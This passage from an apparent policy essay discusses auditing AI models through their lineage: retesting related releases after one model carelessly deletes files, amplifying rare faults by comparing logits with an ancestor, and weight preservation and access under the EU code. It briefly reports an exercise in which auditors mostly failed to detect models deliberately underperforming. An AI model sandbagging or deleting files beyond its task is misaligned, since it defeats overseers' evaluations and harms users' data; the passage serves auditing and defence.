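| D | New base, worked examples written by B | Retest, and search the examples for deleted files |
| E | New base, answers graded by B | Retest, and check whether B rewards careless deletion |
| F | New base, but B was the reference in its safety assessment | Reassess F for the risks where it relied on B |
| G | No known connection | Routine tests only |

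A list of the models related to B through their weights would contain only A and C. To find D, E and F, the auditor also has to know about the training text, graders and safety paperwork. If the fault came from software used in all the training runs, G would also need a retest.

Without the lineage, the auditor has to retest all six other releases and can't tell which to retest first. The auditor also doesn't know which models from other companies, if any, were built on B.

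If the test is easy to run, the auditor should run it on all seven models anyway. Knowing the lineage still helps the auditor interpret a clean result. Suppose C has a 50% chance of having the fault, G has a 1% chance, and the test misses the fault 30% of the time. After one clean test, the chance is still 23% for C but only 0.3% for G. These numbers are invented, but they show why an auditor should keep testing C after it passes, perhaps with different wording.

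Lineage also affects where a fault needs to be repaired. If the fault is in the base model, fixing B's post-training leaves A unprotected, and the company may reintroduce the fault with its next product. If the fault began in B's post-training, the company can leave the base model alone.

### The case for testing only the released model

Many people would say that attention to ancestry is a distraction, and that auditors should test the released model, with its safeguards and instructions, because that is what customers use. A clean ancestor proves little about a descendant after heavy reinforcement learning, and a good model may descend from a faulty one. If the budget covers only one thorough evaluation, the auditor should evaluate the released model.

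Much of the evidence suggests that auditors still need to test a model even when they know its lineage. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed in ways that mattered for safety within three months, and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform very differently on hacking tests despite having identical weights. Diffing, which compares a model with its parent, works best on narrow training, which companies rarely use for a flagship model. Knowing the lineage can also create false confidence, for example if a developer skips tests because the parent passed them.

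The argument is weakest for rare behaviours. If B deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing. An auditor would need to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Users of a popular product can run that many very quickly, so they may find the fault before the auditor does.

With the ancestor's logits, the auditor may be able to make the behaviour more common. Kocher and colleagues describe a method called logit difference amplification, which exaggerates the changes between the two models as the descendant writes:

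amplified score = descendant's score + α × (descendant's score − ancestor's score)

The auditor chooses α, the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose the deletion depends on one token, which has a probability of one in a million in the ancestor and one in 10,000 in B, so training has made it about 100 times as likely. Setting α to 1 applies the same increase again, which raises the probability to about one in 100. The auditor then needs only 300 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the deletion at least once.

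Real behaviours usually depend on many tokens, and too much amplification makes the text incoherent. The method also can't amplify a fault that ancestor and descendant have equally. An amplified model may do things that the released model would almost never do, so the auditor still has to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in the released model. Auditors can use amplification to find out what to test for, but they should base their final judgment on the released model.

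Some faults may escape both approaches. Kocher and colleagues mention an exercise in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

### Getting access to the ancestors

An ancestor is useful to an auditor only if someone still has its weights. When a company publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek does, outsiders can keep copies after the product is retired. For closed models, auditors depend on the company to keep the weights and provide access. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models it would use significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This would help an auditor compare one Claude release with another, but the promise doesn't clearly cover unreleased bases or intermediate checkpoints,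 and it doesn't give outsiders access.

The EU code doesn't require companies to keep old weights for audits, and it lets them stop protecting a model's weights once they have securely deleted them. Deletion reduces the risk of theft, but auditors can then no longer diff or amplify against that model. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the base model and a few checkpoints from each stage in secure storage, since a complete set would cost more and give thieves more to steal.

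Companies could disclose lineage confidentially. Under the code, they send the AI Office a report that describes how they developed a model and how its training differed from that of their other models on the market. They also have to describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which could reveal graders and generators of synthetic data that a public summary leaves out. EU law protects the confidentiality of these reports. But the European Commission notes that this part of the code is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The independent experts who led its drafting expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

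External evaluators working under the code should get suitable access to the model's activations and logits, to a version with few safeguards, and to relevant training data and past test results. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It doesn't mention access to the model's ancestors, although the list is open-ended enough to include them. Without that access, an evaluator could have the released model's logits but no ancestor's logits to subtract from them.

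Evaluators embedded in a company could check lineage most directly, by looking up which checkpoint a training run loaded. They could then publish only the list of products that need retesting. Customers would have to trust the evaluators but would no longer have to infer lineage from prices and version numbers.
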